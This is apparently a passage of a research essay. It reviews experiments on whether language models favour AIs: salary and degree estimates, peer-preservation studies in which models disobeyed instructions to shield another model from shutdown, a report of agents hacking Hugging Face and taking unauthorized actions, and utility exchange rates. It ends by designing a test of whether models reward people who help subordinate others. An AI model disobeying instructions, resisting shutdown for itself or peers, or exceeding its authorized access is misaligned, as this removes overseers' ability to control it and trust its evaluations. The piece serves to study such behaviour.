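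The researchers therefore compared the models' estimates with official American records. The models overestimated salaries for AI-related jobs by 11.0 per cent on average, and those for other jobs matched by occupation, state, industry and level by 3.5 per cent. They then swapped the job titles within 495 matched pairs and kept every other detail the same. An AI-related title raised the estimate by about 10 per cent, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7 per cent more.

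The models also estimated the number of degrees and other qualifications awarded by university and college programmes. Relative to the true figures, their estimates were about 28 per cent higher for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes. This comparison makes a general bias towards technology a less likely explanation. All eleven models gave relatively higher estimates for AI on both salaries and qualifications.

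A model could produce these results without favouring AI systems as a group. The salaries belong to people and the degrees go to human students, and a model trained on a lot of excited writing about AI could overestimate both. If employers used such estimates to set pay, people in AI jobs might benefit, but only because the model had misjudged the labour market. To find out whether models favour AIs, researchers have to vary who receives the benefit.

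### Do models protect other AIs?

Some experiments put another AI's interests at stake. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that all eight models tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to protect another model from shutdown, and did so more for models that had cooperated with them.

This could naturally be read as loyalty among AIs. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* places it in a sequence that begins with individual models resisting changes to their own preferences. On that reading, a model that protects itself might come to protect other AIs.

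A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), casts doubt on this. It confirmed that models protect their peers, and more so after good cooperation, although some of its rates differed considerably from the original ones. It then replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would be fired after a bad evaluation, keeping the same history of cooperation. Across the four models tested, protection for the human did not differ significantly from protection for the AI.

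The samples were small enough to miss a modest difference, and newer models may behave differently. Still, if loyalty to AIs were the main cause, the models should have protected the human employee noticeably less. They seem to have been responding to a colleague in trouble, whether human or AI. Such protection remains a problem for anyone who needs an honest evaluation.

The same post mentions that OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took unauthorized actions to help one another. Agents can cooperate like this without preferring AIs to people.

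The effect of past cooperation may matter more to would-be collaborators than the comparison between AIs and people. A model that bends the rules for a good colleague might also bend them for a person who had helped it. But the cooperation in these experiments was ordinary work, and nobody had earned a good record by harming others.

### Whose lives count for more?

A model could also value some people above others before anyone had helped it. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tried to measure this by asking models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries. From the choices it gave each outcome a score, called a utility, and fitted a curve showing how the score rose with the number of people:

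U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b can differ by country. The exchange rate between two countries is the pair of numbers of lives at which their curves give the same score. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives scored the same as one Japanese life. The paper also found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain people.

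These numbers became well known, but they depend heavily on how the question is worded. The blogger nostalgebraist reran part of the experiment with wording that made clear that the people not chosen would die, and GPT-4o's rate fell from about six American lives for one Japanese life to fewer than two. A participant in the discussion of *Frontier LLM Race/Sex Exchange Rates* explains that a model may have taken the original question to ask which news it would rather hear, not whom it would save. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote *Utility Engineering*, replied to such criticism that letting models reason before they answered brought the rates much closer to one.

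The finding that GPT-4o put itself first has a similar weakness, because the question referred to the model as "you". Nostalgebraist found that the smaller GPT-4o-mini valued extra years of healthy life much more for "you" than for "an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture", so it may not have been treating "you" as an AI.

Arctotherium's *Frontier LLM Race/Sex Exchange Rates* applied a similar method to newer models in October 2025 and found only one that was roughly egalitarian across race and sex. Yet the models gave very different values to "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", two names for the same people, so at least some of the exchange rates must reflect how pleasant or unpleasant a description sounds.

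Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task the model was doing when it made the choice. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices, some with no context and others while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of different kinds of outcomes stayed the same, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. With a shift that size, a model that valued two lives equally in one task might value one of them at about two and a half times the other in the next.

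Some of this variation may come from the models imitating writers. A model drafting a Reddit post may choose what a typical Reddit user would choose, which is weak evidence of how it would act as a hospital administrator. But AI systems usually work within some task or role, so their treatment of people could vary in the same way. A system that favoured a group while writing news articles might not favour it in other tasks.

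*Utility Engineering* has one result that bears more directly on domination. It rated outcomes by how much power they would give an AI and compared these ratings with the models' preferences. Most of the more capable models strongly opposed outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, but some did not. These are stated preferences, which may not predict what a model does with real authority.

### A test of rewards for subordinating others

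None of these experiments tests whether a model rewards a person for helping to subordinate other people. They vary who wrote a text, whether a colleague is human, or where someone comes from, but not what a person has done to others on an AI's behalf. The existing results could support the prediction that a model would penalize such a helper because it opposes coercive power, or that it would reward one out of loyalty to cooperative colleagues.

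A direct test could adapt the points game. The model being tested would play an AI agent that administers a simulated cooperative of twenty people, who share computing time and vote on the rules. It would read a record of the past year, then divide 100 hours of computing time between two members, one who has been helpful and one who has done nothing notable. The researchers would write four versions of the record.

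| Whom the member helped | Help that harmed nobody | Help that took the vote away from ten other members |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent | A | B |
| A human manager | C | D |

The help should save the same amount of work in all four versions, and the instructions should not mention rewards. If each letter stands for the hours the helper receives, B − A measures how many more hours the model gives for help that subordinated others. D − C measures the same difference when the help went to a human manager. (B − A) − (D − C) then measures how many extra hours the model gives specifically for subordinating people to an AI. For instance, if helpers received 60 hours in A, 70 in B, 60 in C and 62 in D, the result would be 8 extra hours.

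Another version should include a member who refused to help take away the votes. In the game with two groups, a group might help because it fears being the only one to refuse, so it matters whether a model punishes refusal as well as whether it rewards help.

The researchers could also vary the timing, so that in some runs the agent still needs the helper and in others it already controls the cooperative. If the reward shrank once the agent was secure, its helpers would be in much the same position as the Iljinhoe after annexation. Other runs could let the agent promise a reward beforehand and measure how often it kept the promise.

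The earlier studies suggest several precautions. The test should use different wordings and tasks, let models reason before they decide, and have the agent transfer the hours instead of saying what it would do. People should play the administrator too, since they might also reward a helper who had disenfranchised others. A model might still behave better because it recognized that it was being tested, so finding no premium would be weaker evidence than finding one.

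If B were well below A, the model would be penalizing collaboration, which would give people a reason to refuse. If B were higher than A across many tasks, people who helped an AI against their neighbours would have some grounds to expect a reward, at least while it needed them.
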